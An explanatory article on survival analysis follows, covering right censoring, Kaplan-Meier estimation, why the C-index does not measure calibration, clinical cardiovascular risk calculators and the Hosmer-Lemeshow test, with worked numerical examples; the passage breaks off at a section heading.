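# Checking a patient's predicted chance of surviving to a fixed time: 1-calibration and the Brier score

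## Survival probabilities, censoring and calibration

A survival prediction model uses what doctors know about a patient at a starting point, such as age, tumour stage and blood results at diagnosis, to estimate the patient's chance of being alive at later times. Many of these models give a single number, such as a 70% chance of being alive in five years. 1-calibration and the Brier score are two ways to check such predictions against what later happened. 1-calibration compares predicted with observed deaths in groups of patients at one fixed time. The Brier score averages the squared difference between each patient's predicted probability and actual outcome.

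1-calibration and the Brier score belong to survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event. It grew out of the study of mortality. In 1693, Edmond Halley used a table of births and deaths from what is now Wrocław to calculate the probability of dying within the next year, which he then used to price annuities (Chen, *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes*, 2024). The same mathematics applies to other events, such as a relapse or a coma patient waking up.

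People with a terminal diagnosis ask how long they will live, and what their chance is of living one year, or five. *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (Haider, Hoehn and colleagues, 2020) starts from these questions. Suppose a model gives a patient a 70% chance of living five years. That patient's outcome can't show whether the prediction was right, because a 70% chance allows for both survival and death. Checking the model's predictions requires many patients and a record of who was alive at five years, which is harder to get than one might expect.

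### The survival function and the horizon

Write T for the time from the starting point to death and x for the patient's characteristics, which statisticians call covariates. The survival function is

S(t | x) = P(T > t | X = x),

the probability that a patient with characteristics x lives beyond time t. It starts at 1 and can only fall. Chen insists on a precise time zero, since a five-year probability counted from diagnosis differs from one counted from surgery.

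The horizon, t\*, is the fixed time for which survival is predicted, here five years. The true survival function can't be observed, so a model estimates it. The patient is told the model's estimate at the horizon, the survival probability S(t\*|x). Risk is one minus this probability. In *Survival Analysis Part I*, Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) report that five-year survival was 29% among 825 women with ovarian cancer in Edinburgh, so the five-year risk of death was 71%.

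The prediction can be any probability from 0 to 1, but the outcome at the horizon t\* is either 1, if the patient died by t\* (T ≤ t\*), or 0, if the patient lived past it (T > t\*).

### Patients whose outcome nobody knows

Follow-up often ends before death does. The study closes, or the patient moves away, or some other event makes further follow-up impossible. All that remains is a lower bound on the survival time, and this is right censoring. Three patients show what it does to a five-year check:

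- Patient 1 died one year after diagnosis. The outcome at five years is 1.
- Patient 2 was alive at the last visit, six years after diagnosis. The date of death is unknown, so this patient counts as censored, but the outcome at five years is certain: 0.
- Patient 3 was alive after two years and then lost contact with the clinic. Death may have come in the third year or in the thirtieth, so the outcome at five years could be either 0 or 1.

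A data set has two entries for each patient. The first is the time of death or last contact, whichever came first, written Y = min(T, C), where T is the time of death and C is the time at which follow-up would end. The second shows whether Y is a time of death. As Komiyama and Matsuda (2026) note in *Partial Identification of Survival Prediction Performance under Dependent Right Censoring*, these entries show whether each patient was alive at a fixed time, except for patients censored before that time. A later horizon therefore tends to leave more patients whose status is unknown, like Patient 3.

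Many patients in a study can be censored. *Position* (Lillelund, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate survival models, mentions a 23-year prostate cancer study in which roughly 68–80% of the men did not die of prostate cancer and so counted as censored.

Counting patients like Patient 3 as alive at five years makes the observed risk too low if some of them have died. Leaving them out makes the observed risk too high even when patients drop out for reasons unrelated to health, because it removes a larger share of survivors than of deaths. Someone who dies in the first year has at most a year to lose touch with the clinic, while a survivor has to stay in touch for all five.

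### Building a Kaplan-Meier estimate

The standard remedy for a group of patients is the estimator that Kaplan and Meier published in 1958. It splits survival to five years into a chain of shorter survivals and estimates each link from the patients still under observation at the time. At each time t_i at which somebody dies, let n_i be the number at risk, meaning alive and still followed just before t_i, and let d_i be the number who die then. The estimated chance of getting past t_i, for someone who has reached it, is 1 − d_i/n_i. The Kaplan-Meier estimate multiplies these factors:

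S(t) = product of (1 − d_i/n_i) over all death times t_i ≤ t.

Add a fourth patient, who died three years after diagnosis, and the calculation is short.

| Time | What happens | At risk just before | Factor | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Patient 1 dies | 4 | 3/4 | 0.75 |
| 2 years | Patient 3 is lost | 3 | none | 0.75 |
| 3 years | Patient 4 dies | 2 | 1/2 | 0.375 |
| 5 years | Horizon; only Patient 2 remains | 1 | none | 0.375 |

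The loss of Patient 3 contributes no factor of its own, so the curve stays flat at two years. It does reduce the next denominator, because the number at risk falls whenever a patient dies or leaves. Patient 4's death therefore counts as one in two instead of one in three. The result, 37.5%, lies between the 33% from excluding Patient 3 and the 50% from assuming that Patient 3 lived.

We can also get this estimate by giving each patient a weight of one quarter at the start. When Patient 3 is lost to follow-up, that quarter is split equally between the two patients still under observation, who then have a weight of three eighths each. One of them dies and the other reaches the horizon, so the estimated survival probability is three eighths, or 37.5%.

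Clark and colleagues note that the method uses each patient's data for as long as that patient is known to be event-free, and that without censoring it gives the proportion of patients still alive. They also warn that confidence limits are often wide at the far end of the curve. In the example, the estimate after year three depends entirely on one person.

### Why patients leave follow-up

Passing Patient 3's share to Patients 2 and 4 assumes that Patient 3 had the same prospects after year two as the people who stayed. Whether this is reasonable depends on why Patient 3 left. Lillelund and colleagues distinguish three situations.

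Under random censoring, a patient's censoring time C is independent of their survival time T. For example, the study may end, or the patient may move house for reasons unrelated to health. Under this assumption, the Kaplan-Meier estimate is valid for the whole group.

Under independent censoring, dropping out may be associated with survival across the whole group, but the covariates account for the association. Tumour grade, for example, can affect both how long patients live and how likely they are to drop out. In an invented group of 200 patients, 100 have low-grade tumours and 80% of them survive five years, while 100 have high-grade tumours and 20% of them do, so true survival in the whole group is 50%. Half the high-grade patients leave right after diagnosis, before anyone has died, for reasons unrelated to their survival, and everyone else stays to the end. Of the 150 who remain, 80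 low-grade and 10 high-grade patients survive, so the pooled Kaplan-Meier estimate is 90/150, or 60%, which is ten points too high. The estimates within each grade are still correct, at 80% and 20%, and averaging them over the original 200 patients gives the true 50%.

Censoring is dependent when it is related to survival time even among patients with the same covariates. Clark and colleagues mention patients who withdraw from a trial because of drug toxicity or a worsening condition. In the example, suppose the 50 high-grade patients who left were the ones who felt worst, and none of them lived five years. If 10 of the 50 who stayed lived five years, as before, true five-year survival among high-grade patients is 10/100, or 10%. The estimate for that grade is still 20%, because it uses only the patients who stayed.

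The term "independent censoring" is used in two ways. Chen, like Lillelund and colleagues, uses it to mean that survival and censoring times are independent given the covariates. For a method that does not use covariates, Komiyama and Matsuda use it to mean that the censoring time is independent of both the survival time and the covariates. If a paper assumes independent censoring without defining it, either meaning is possible.

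A bigger difficulty is that the data generally cannot show which situation holds. The records of the 50 patients who left are the same whether ten of them lived or none did. Komiyama and Matsuda, citing a 1975 result by Tsiatis, note that different relations between survival and censoring can produce the same observed data. This problem does not arise in simulations, because the simulator knows both the survival and censoring times. *Survival In-Context* (2026), for instance, includes artificial data sets in which censoring and survival may share a cause missing from the covariates. With real patients, the assumption has to rest on knowledge of why people left the study.

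Without any assumption, the data give only a range for the proportion who survived. Of the four patients above, one certainly lived five years and one might have, so between 25% and 50% survived. The range is narrow when few patients are lost, and Clark and colleagues expect very little bias in that case. If a third of the patients were lost, the range would span 33 percentage points.

### What it means for a probability to be right

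Return to the patient who heard 70%, which is a risk of 30%. A model is calibrated at the horizon if, for every value p that it predicts,

P(death by t\* | predicted risk = p) = p.

If predictions are calibrated, about 30% of the patients given a 30% risk of dying by the horizon die by then, as do about 5% of those given 5% and about 80% of those given 80%. Haider and colleagues use weather forecasts as an example. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain for each of ten days, it should rain on about three of them, and if the chance is 80% for each of twenty days, it should rain on about sixteen. A single dry day after an 80% forecast doesn't show that the forecaster is poorly calibrated.

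Lillelund and colleagues give a medical example of poor calibration. A model predicts a 70% chance of surviving the next year for each of 100 patients, but only 50 survive. The predicted risk of death was 30% and the observed risk was 50%. This gap is far too large to be due to chance, because if the true survival probability were 70%, the number of survivors would usually be within about nine of 70.

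The definition groups patients by their predicted probability rather than by their characteristics. *Machine Learning Support for Decision-Making in Kidney Transplantation* describes the ideal check, which is to follow 100 patients identical to the one asking and count how many are alive at t\*. Real data sets don't contain 100 identical patients, so the usual check, 1-calibration, groups patients with similar predictions, who may otherwise have little in common.

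Discrimination, which is separate from calibration, is how well a model ranks patients who die sooner as higher risk than those who die later or survive. It is commonly measured by the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that the model ranks in the right order.

### Kinds of prediction tool

Only some prognostic tools produce predictions that can be calibrated. Haider and colleagues classify the tools by whether they produce a score or a probability, whether the result refers to one time, many times or no particular time, and whether it is specific to the patient or shared by a group. Four of the resulting kinds are most relevant here.

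**Risk scores** only put patients in order. The best-known source of them is the Cox proportional hazards model, in which the death rate at time t among patients still alive is

h(t | x) = λ₀(t) · exp(β·x).

Here λ₀(t) is a baseline death rate common to everyone, β·x is a weighted sum of the patient's characteristics, and exp(β·x) is the patient's score. A patient whose score is twice another's has twice the death rate at every moment, but their five-year risks also depend on the baseline rate. Doubling the death rate squares the survival probability, so the same two scores could give five-year survival probabilities of 98% and 96% with a low baseline rate, or 60% and 36% with a higher one.

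Some products report a score along with an outcome rate observed in a group of patients. ArteraAI Breast, for example, computes a score from microscope images of a breast tumour and the patient's age, tumour size and lymph node status. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the software bins the score, and the patient's report gives the rates of distant metastasis observed at five and ten years in the validation data.

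**Single-horizon probabilities** directly give a patient's chance of surviving to a fixed time. The usual example is the Gail model, available online as the National Cancer Institute's *Breast Cancer Risk Assessment Tool*, which estimates how likely a woman is to get invasive breast cancer within five years, and also by the age of 90. Here, "surviving" to the horizon means reaching it without the disease. A more recent device, Allix5, estimates the five-year probability of breast cancer from a screening mammogram. When the FDA (2025) authorised Allix5, it required makers of such devices to compare predicted with observed risk across the whole range of risk expected in the intended patients, and to include an adjustment for censoring in their testing plans.

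**Group survival curves** give a probability of surviving to any given time, but the probabilities are the same for everyone in the group, whether a fit 45-year-old or a frail 80-year-old. Haider and colleagues show a Kaplan-Meier curve for 128 patients with stage-4 stomach cancer, in which 95% live at least 2 months, 50% at least 11 months and 5% at least 51 months.

An **individual survival curve** gives S(t|x) for one patient at every time t. A Cox model can produce these curves if the baseline rate is also estimated. Several machine learning methods can produce them too, including random survival forests, which combine many decision trees.

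The height of a full survival curve at t\* is the predicted probability of surviving to that time. For the stomach cancer group, the curve's height at 11 months is 50%, so the risk of dying by then is also 50%. The methods for checking a five-year probability therefore also work for a model that predicts whole curves, provided the curves extend to five years. One of the Kaplan-Meier curves in the same paper stops at 83 months with 12% of patients still alive, so it can't be used to read off a ten-year probability. Good calibration at one horizon does not guarantee good calibration at another, and the same set of curves can be calibrated at one year and badly off at five.

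## Why good ranking does not make a probability right

Haider and colleagues write that a probability is a label for an individual patient, while a risk score has meaning only beside other patients' scores. For example, a patient can understand a 70% chance of living five years on its own, but a risk score of 3.2 means nothing to the patient without knowing that most patients score below 2. They conclude that researchers should check tools that give probabilities with measures such as 1-calibration or the Brier score. Researchers often use the C-index instead, which measures only how well a tool ranks patients.

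### What the C-index counts

Formally, the C-index is the probability that the model gives the higher risk score to whichever of two patients dies first,

C = P(M(x_i) > M(x_j) | T_i < T_j),

where M(x) is the model's risk score for a patient with characteristics x. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Haider and colleagues give an example of five patients who died at times 1, 3, 4, 6 and 9 and had risk scores of 6, 3, 5, 2 and 4. The scores put seven of the ten possible pairs of patients in the right order, so the C-index is 0.7. They wrongly rank the patient who died at time 3 as lower risk than the patients who died at 4 and 9, and the patient who died at 6 as lower risk than the one who died at 9.

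Censoring removes pairs from the count. If the third patient had left the study at time 4 instead of dying then, we would not know whether this patient outlived the last two, so those two pairs would drop out. That would leave five correct pairs out of eight, or 0.625, even though the model and its scores are the same. Ties also complicate the count, and a common convention gives half a point when two patients have equal scores. Sierra, McLean and colleagues (2026) found in *The C-Index Multiverse* that software packages handle ties and censoring differently, so two implementations of the same C-index can give different values for the same model.

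The formula uses the scores only to determine which of two is larger. If g is any strictly increasing function, then g(M(x_i)) > g(M(x_j)) exactly when M(x_i) > M(x_j), so replacing every score M with g(M) does not change the C-index. The five scores above could stand for death risks of 60%, 30%, 50%, 20% and 40%, or of 6%, 3%, 5%, 2% and 4%. The average risk is 40% in the first case and 4% in the second, but the C-index is 0.7 in both.

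*Smooth Concordance Metrics for Survival Models* (2026) points out that the size of the difference between two predictions doesn't affect the ranking score either. A pair with predicted risks of 41% and 40% counts as much as a pair with 90% and 10%. Similarly, Lillelund and colleagues note that a model that predicts time of death could predict twice the true survival time for every patient and still rank them all correctly.

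### One ranking, different treatment decisions

Suppose four patients have true five-year survival probabilities of 90%, 70%, 50% and 30%, and a model predicts half the true probability for each patient. Their doctor offers an aggressive treatment to anyone whose chance of survival is below 50%.

| True survival probability | Model's prediction | Treat, going by the truth? | Treat, going by the model? |
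|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | no | yes |
| 70% | 35% | no | yes |
| 50% | 25% | no | yes |
| 30% | 15% | yes | yes |

The model ranks the patients in their true order, so its C-index equals that of the true probabilities. But the doctor now treats four patients instead of one. With 100 patients of each kind, the model predicts 280 deaths, and about 160 occur.

If a model instead halves each patient's risk of death, the predicted survival probabilities are 95%, 85%, 75% and 65%. The doctor then treats nobody, although the C-index is still the same.

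A doctor who knew that the first model halved every probability could move the threshold to 25% and treat the right patient. But someone has to discover the halving by comparing predicted with observed deaths, which is a check of calibration. The developers could use the same comparison to correct the model's probabilities.

Thresholds of this kind are common in heart medicine. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a test of two calculators of ten-year cardiovascular risk on two million patients in the United Kingdom. The two ranked patients about equally well, scoring 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham on a measure similar to the C-index. QRISK2 was well calibrated, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select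 206. Anyone who chose between them by ranking alone would have picked NICE Framingham, despite its poorer calibration.

### True risks can get a lower C-index than false ones

In these examples, the wrong probabilities were at least in the right order. But Blanche, Kattan and Gerds (2018) prove in *The c-index is not proper for the evaluation of t-year predicted risks* that, when the aim is to predict risk at a fixed horizon, a model that ranks patients in the wrong order can get a higher C-index than the true risks.

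The reason is that five-year risk concerns whether a patient dies within five years, while the C-index also depends on when. Imagine two types of patient. Of type A, 30% die in year 1 and the rest outlive the follow-up. Of type B, 40% die in year 5 and the rest outlive the follow-up. Type B has the higher five-year risk, so a correct model ranks B above A. Now pair one patient of each type:

- With probability 0.30, A dies in year 1 and is therefore first, whatever happens to B.
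- With probability 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28, A survives and B dies in year 5, so B is first.
- With probability 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42, both outlive the follow-up and the pair doesn't count.

Ranking B higher is correct in 0.28/0.58, or 48%, of the pairs that count, and ranking A higher is correct in the other 52%. If the two types are equally common and pairs of the same type earn half a point as ties, ranking by the true five-year risks gives an overall C-index of 0.491. This is below the 0.5 expected from random ranking, while the reverse order gives 0.509.

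Blanche and colleagues construct a more extreme example. Every patient has the same risk of dying by the horizon, about 63%, but a marker affects the timing. At one end of the marker's range, patients die either very early or long after the horizon, and at the other end their deaths cluster around it. Because the true risks are equal, they tie every pair of patients and have a C-index of 50%. A Cox model that ranks patients by the marker has a C-index of 61.9%, although the marker has no bearing on the risk at the horizon. Cutting off the follow-up at the horizon raises the wrong model's C-index to 67.9%.

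Blanche and colleagues also show that this cannot happen if a single ranking of patients matches the order of their true death rates at every moment of the follow-up, because the true risks then get the highest possible C-index. A population that follows a Cox model meets this condition, because the ratio between two patients' death rates never changes. Types A and B do not meet it, because A has the higher death rate in year 1 and B has the higher death rate in year 5. Fitting a Cox model to such patients does not solve the problem, because the condition is about the patients' true death rates. Researchers cannot fully verify the condition from data, and Blanche and colleagues think that effects that change over time are often the more realistic assumption when follow-up is long.

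Gandy and Matcham (2022), in *A Proper Concordance Index for Time-Varying Risk*, adapt the concordance index for models in which the order of patients' death rates changes over time. They compare patients by death rate instead of by a single risk. This is suited to judging who is in the most danger at a given moment, which is different from predicting who will be alive at five years.

For a fixed horizon, Blanche and colleagues recommend the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. At horizon t\* it is

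AUC = P(M(x_i) > M(x_j) | T_i ≤ t\*, T_j > t\*),

the probability that a patient who died by the horizon had a higher predicted risk than a patient who lived past it. A death in year 1 and a death in year 5 now count alike. In a mixed pair, B dies and A lives with probability 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28, while A dies and B lives with probability 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18. The correct order is right in 0.28/0.46 of these pairs, or 61%. In general, no prediction based on the same patient characteristics can have a higher AUC than the true risk.

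The choice between the AUC and the C-index can matter with real patients. In a data set on survival without a liver transplant, Blanche and colleagues ranked patients by blood clotting time alone. At eight years, the AUC for clotting time was close to 50%, no better than chance, while the C-index suggested some ability to discriminate at every horizon. They meant the comparison as an illustration and did not account for statistical uncertainty.

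But the AUC still measures ranking. If the four kinds of patient in the treatment example are equally common, the true probabilities and the halved predictions both have an AUC of 0.76 at five years. Predicting risks of 4% for type B and 3% for type A, instead of 40% and 30%, would not change the AUC either.

A model can have a low AUC even when its probabilities are accurate, because patients with similar risks are hard to rank. In *Risk prediction for individual patients*, van Dalen (2026) simulated 100,000 people whose outcomes followed their risk scores exactly, so that 1% of those with a score of 1% had the event, and so on up the scale. This perfectly calibrated model had an AUC of only 0.67 when the scores had a bell-shaped distribution, 0.83 when they were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and 0.72 when they were spread evenly from 0 to 50%.

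### The pooled cohort equations

One of the main calculators American doctors use, the pooled cohort equations, has had this problem. The equations date from 2013 and estimate a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack, a stroke or death from coronary heart disease. Prevention guidelines rely on them, notably for deciding who should take cholesterol-lowering statins. *Clinical Implications of Revised Pooled Cohort Equations*, which draws on six US cohorts, found that the equations overestimated risk by an average of 20% across risk groups.

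The Pooled Cohort Equations ranked people acceptably, with a C statistic of 0.78, in a community study that the American College of Cardiology's *Performance of ACC/AHA Pooled Cohort CV Risk Equations* (2023) summarises. (Medical papers use "C statistic" for both the C-index and the AUC.) The average predicted risk was also close to the observed rate, at 5.68% against 5.22%. But among people with a predicted risk above 10%, who are the most likely to be offered treatment, the prediction was too high by 4.3 percentage points. If the average prediction in that group had been 15%, fewer than 11% of its members would have had an event.

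The American Heart Association developed a successor, the PREVENT equations, from data on more than six million people. According to *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*, they leave out race, add kidney function and allow for the chance of dying of something else first. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* compared the two calculators on 298,276 patients aged 40 to 79. Their C statistics were similar, but the older equations substantially overestimated risk in every racial and ethnic group, while PREVENT's predictions were close to the observed rates. *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations* (Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues, 2024) looked at fatal events and found an improvement in both ranking and calibration.

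Because of the change in the probabilities, 17.3 million adults who qualified for preventive statins under the old equations would no longer qualify under PREVENT, according to U.S. Medicine's *VA Researchers Helped Lead Study on Overestimation of ASCVD Risk*. About 4.1 million of them already take the drugs.

The older equations that PREVENT replaced can be better calibrated for some patients. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* split another large US cohort by whether patients had received statins. The older equations overestimated risk in the cohort as a whole, but for patients who had never taken statins they were close to the observed risk at most levels, while PREVENT underestimated it. One plausible reason is that statins prevent some events, so a correct forecast of risk without treatment looks too high in a population where many people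 are treated. Someone deciding whether to start a statin wants to know the risk without it. Patients who never took statins are an imperfect guide to that risk, since doctors may have had reasons for not prescribing statins to them, but the result shows that a calibration check has to specify which patients the probability describes and what treatment it assumes.

The numbers changed again when *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* tested the two American calculators and a Chinese one, China-PAR, on 63,845 men and 15,652 women in China. The table shows the reported over- and underestimates as the number of events that occurred for every 100 predicted.

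| Calculator | C-index, men | Events per 100 predicted, men | C-index, women | Events per 100 predicted, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled cohort equations | 0.675 | 65 | 0.735 | 85 |
| China-PAR | 0.685 | 82 | 0.738 | 52 |
| PREVENT | 0.685 | 129 | 0.737 | 103 |

For women, the C-indexes differ by at most 0.003, yet China-PAR predicted nearly twice as many events as occurred, while PREVENT predicted about the right number. For men, China-PAR and PREVENT have the same C-index to three decimals, but one predicted too many events and the other too few.

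### When the order is the decision

Some decisions need only a ranking. Haider and colleagues give the example of a single donor liver that should go to the patient who would otherwise die first. Of the four patients in the treatment example, the one with a 30% chance of survival comes first under both the true and the halved probabilities. A hospital with ten intensive care places and thirty candidates also needs only a ranking if its rule is to admit the ten at highest risk. Lillelund and colleagues therefore recommend the C-index or the AUC for studies that aim to prioritise patients for a scarce resource.

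For the liver, the C-index even has an advantage over the AUC, because the question is who would die first. A patient of type A is slightly more likely to die before a patient of type B than after, so the order that was wrong for five-year risk is right here. Blanche and colleagues object to the C-index only for predictions at a fixed horizon, and accept that it may be useful for judging a predicted order of event times.

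Ranking alone may not be enough if the liver should go to whoever gains the most from it. Suppose a transplant would raise one patient's five-year survival probability from 9% to 36%, a gain of 27 points, and another's from 49% to 81%, a gain of 32. A model that predicts the square root of each probability keeps all four in order, but it gives 30% and 60% for the first patient and 70% and 90% for the second. The predicted gains are then 30 and 20 points, so the liver goes to the first patient, who would gain less. Calculating a gain reliably requires the probabilities themselves to be right.

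### Do better rankings bring better probabilities?

Lillelund and colleagues describe, and then reply to, a practical defence of the C-index by researchers who develop survival models. A new method may have many uses, so its developers want a general measure of performance. The C-index does not depend on how common deaths are or on whether the model has the baseline death rate right. They also argue that, in practice, a model that improves the C-index usually improves other measures too.

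A Cox model can rank patients without the baseline rate, which makes comparisons across populations easier, but it needs that rate to turn a score into a probability. Van Calster and colleagues point out that a model developed where a disease is common may overestimate risk where it is rarer. A hospital that adopted such a model could find that its C-index was unchanged but its probabilities were far too high.

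It is harder to settle whether models that rank better usually also have lower error and better calibration. In their reply, Lillelund and colleagues say that good ranking does not imply calibrated probabilities, and that the gap is probably widest for models trained only to rank. They name two, DeepSurv and a hierarchical model, that had poor error and calibration when researchers reproduced them. These examples show that the improvements don't always occur together, but they don't refute the claim that they usually do, and Lillelund and colleagues don't report how often the measures agree.

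One of their own simulations gives some support to each side. They trained Cox models on artificial data in which censoring depended more and more strongly on the time of death, then checked the predictions against the true death times. The average C-index fell from 0.634 under random censoring to 0.609 under the strongest dependence. The integrated Brier score, which averages the Brier score over the follow-up period, rose from 0.090 to 0.245. Both measures got worse, which fits the defence. But the C-index fell by only 0.025, about as much as it typically varied between runs, while the integrated Brier score nearly tripled.

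Competing models often differ by even less than that. *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison of guideline-recommended CVD risk prediction models* (2026) tested three cardiovascular calculators on the UK Biobank cohort and found that they had similar discrimination and tended to overestimate risk. Even if better ranking went with better calibration across good and bad models, that would help little in choosing among three that rank patients about equally well.

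Most published studies don't report measures of both ranking and calibration, so we can't tell from them how often a gain in one comes with a gain in the other. Lillelund and colleagues surveyed 92 papers on survival models from 2023 to 2025. Harrell's C-index, the standard version, appeared in 62 (67%). A Brier score, which responds to both ranking and calibration, appeared in 36. Measures of calibration alone were much rarer. One paper set out to predict patient-specific survival probabilities but reported only the C-index.

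Lillelund and colleagues judged that about 72% of the papers they surveyed used evaluation measures that did not fit their aims. To pass, a paper had to use measures that matched its aim and also state, justify or correct for its assumptions about censoring. A paper whose only aim was to rank patients, and which used the C-index, would still fail if it ignored censoring, so the share that used the wrong kind of measure is smaller than 72%. The sample also leans towards machine learning, as they acknowledge, and it includes several of their own papers, most of which they rated as sound.

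Those judgements do not affect the counts of measures. Lillelund and colleagues recommend that papers proposing general methods report at least one measure each of ranking, error and calibration. Only one of the 92 papers reported 1-calibration, and it was about a model designed to work from 55 million patient records.

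## Comparing predicted and observed deaths in groups of patients

1-calibration compares predicted with observed deaths in groups of patients who have similar predictions. We assume for now that we know whether every patient died by the horizon t\*. If some patients left the study before then, we have to estimate the deaths in their groups.

### Building and reading the plot

Haider and colleagues describe the procedure, which has five steps:

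1. Use the model to calculate each patient's risk of dying by the horizon, 1 − S(t\*|x).
2. Sort the patients by this risk.
3. Cut the sorted list into groups of equal size, usually ten.
4. Average the predicted risks in each group. This average times the number of patients is the expected number of deaths.
5. Count the patients in each group who died by the horizon.

In their example, a group of five patients has predicted risks of 32%, 34%, 43%, 43% and 48%. The average is 40%, so the model predicts two deaths.

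In a grouped calibration plot, each point represents a group of patients. Its horizontal position is the group's average predicted risk, and its vertical position is the observed risk, meaning the share of the group that died. The point lies on the diagonal if the two are equal, above it if more patients died than the model predicted, and below it if fewer did. The vertical distance to the diagonal is the size of the error.

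*Predictability of Persistent Frequent Attendance in Primary Care* has plots of this kind for a model that predicts which patients will keep visiting their family doctor unusually often. In the plot for the Amsterdam patients whose records the researchers used to build the model, all ten points are close to the diagonal. In the plot for a second group of Amsterdam patients, eight of the ten predictions were too high.

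The points can also form a line with the wrong slope. Suppose four groups with predicted risks of 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% have observed risks of 20%, 35%, 50% and 65%. This line is too flat because low-risk patients died more often than predicted and high-risk patients less often, so the predictions were too extreme. A common cause is overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in the data used to build it. In *Assessing the calibration of dichotomous outcome models with the calibration belt*, Nattino, Lemeshow and colleagues (2017) fitted a model of hospital deaths to 750 intensive care patients and tested it on 250 others. In the new patients, predicted risks below about 13% were too low and those above about 42% were too high.

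If the observed risks were instead 2%, 26%, 50% and 74%, the line would be too steep because the model's predictions would be closer together than the true risks.

### The Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic

Even a perfect model's points will miss the diagonal by chance. In a group of 50 patients who each have a 40% risk, the observed risk will often be seven points too high or too low. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which dates from 1980, measures whether the differences across all groups are larger than chance would usually produce. Its statistic is

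HL = sum over groups of (O − n·p)² / (n·p·(1 − p)),

where n is the number of patients in a group, p is their average predicted risk and O is the number who died. The expected number of deaths is n·p, so the numerator is the squared difference between observed and expected deaths. The denominator is the variance that the number of deaths would have if every patient in the group had risk p. If the predictions are right, each group therefore adds about 1 to the statistic on average.

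Here is the calculation for 200 patients in four groups of 50.

| Average predicted risk | Expected deaths | Observed deaths | Observed risk | Variance | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 6 | 12% | 4.5 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 10 | 13 | 26% | 8 | 1.13 |
| 40% | 20 | 24 | 48% | 12 | 1.33 |
| 60% | 30 | 36 | 72% | 12 | 3.00 |

The contributions add up to 5.68. To judge whether this total is large, we compare it with a chi-square distribution, which describes the sum of the squares of independent, normally distributed chance errors, each with variance 1. The number of errors in the sum is called the degrees of freedom. The comparison gives a p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated model would get a total at least this large. By convention, a model fails if the p-value is below 0.05.

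A test statistic of 5.68 gives a p-value of about 0.06 with two degrees of freedom and 0.22 with four. The model passes in both cases, but only narrowly with two.

### Fitting data and new data

The right number of degrees of freedom depends on whether the model is tested on the same patients it was fitted to. With G groups, it is G − 2 for the fitting data and G for new data. This rule appears in work by Nattino and colleagues, in the manual for the *estat gof* command in the statistics program Stata, and in *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (Henzi, Puke and colleagues, 2022).

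In new data, the number of deaths in each group can differ from the prediction by chance, independently of the other groups. Fitting a model constrains these differences in the data used to fit it. Hosmer and Lemeshow designed their test for logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. In its usual form, a logistic regression predicts the same total number of deaths as occurred in its fitting data. If three of four groups have one, three and four more deaths than predicted, the fourth must have eight fewer. Fitting also sets the overall slope of predicted against observed risk to its ideal value. The differences are therefore smaller than in new patients, so the statistic must be judged by a stricter standard.

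The figure of G − 2 comes from simulations. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) notes that Hosmer and Lemeshow found that the statistic closely followed this distribution when the model was correct and every group had enough expected events and non-events.

In the worked example, the model predicted 65 deaths and 79 occurred. The model can't be an ordinary logistic regression fitted to these same patients, because the predicted and observed totals would then match. If they are new patients, the correct p-value is 0.22.

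Using G − 2 degrees of freedom for new data makes the test too strict. With four groups, a perfectly calibrated model would fail about 20% of the time instead of 5%, and with ten groups about 11% of the time. Haider and colleagues nonetheless give G − 2 for patients who were not in the training data. The choice often makes no difference. For example, they compare two models on a brain cancer data set using ten groups. The model with a statistic of 5.99 passes and the one with 321.44 fails, whether the test uses eight or ten degrees of freedom.

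Stata's manual shows why it matters to test a model on new data. It splits records of 189 births in half and fits a model of low birth weight to one half. On that half, the statistic is 5.64 on eight degrees of freedom, and the model passes (p = 0.69). On the other half, the statistic is 29.30 on ten degrees of freedom, and the model fails (p = 0.001). Some of the groups are too small for the chi-square distribution to be reliable, though. One group of nine babies had 0.4 expected cases and two observed. That group adds about 7 to the statistic, but the model would still fail without it.

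### The effect of sample size

If the worked example had ten times as many patients, with the same predicted and observed risks, every contribution to the statistic would be ten times as large. The statistic would be 56.8 and the p-value less than one in a billion. The model's errors would still be 2, 6, 8 and 12 percentage points, but it would now clearly fail the test.

This is reasonable up to a point, since more patients give better evidence that an error is real. But in a large enough data set, the test rejects models for errors too small to affect any decision. With 4,000 patients in each of the four groups, it would reject a model that was off by one percentage point in every group (p = 0.04). Henzi and colleagues mention critics who call the test "too powerful" for this reason.

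With few patients, a model can pass the test despite large errors. For four groups of ten patients with the same average predicted risks as before, the predicted numbers of deaths are 1, 2, 4 and 6. If 2, 3, 6 and 8 patients die, the observed risks are 10 to 20 percentage points higher than predicted. Yet the statistic is only 5.07, and the p-value on four degrees of freedom is 0.28.

*Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (Ebrahim and El-Kotory, 2026) compared more than twenty tests, including the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, on simulated data, with 10,000 repetitions for each scenario. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test rarely rejected correct models, but several others were better at detecting wrong ones, especially when the errors were subtle. The simulations covered only logistic regression and two types of error, so the ranking of the tests could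 be different for survival models.

### The number and edges of the groups

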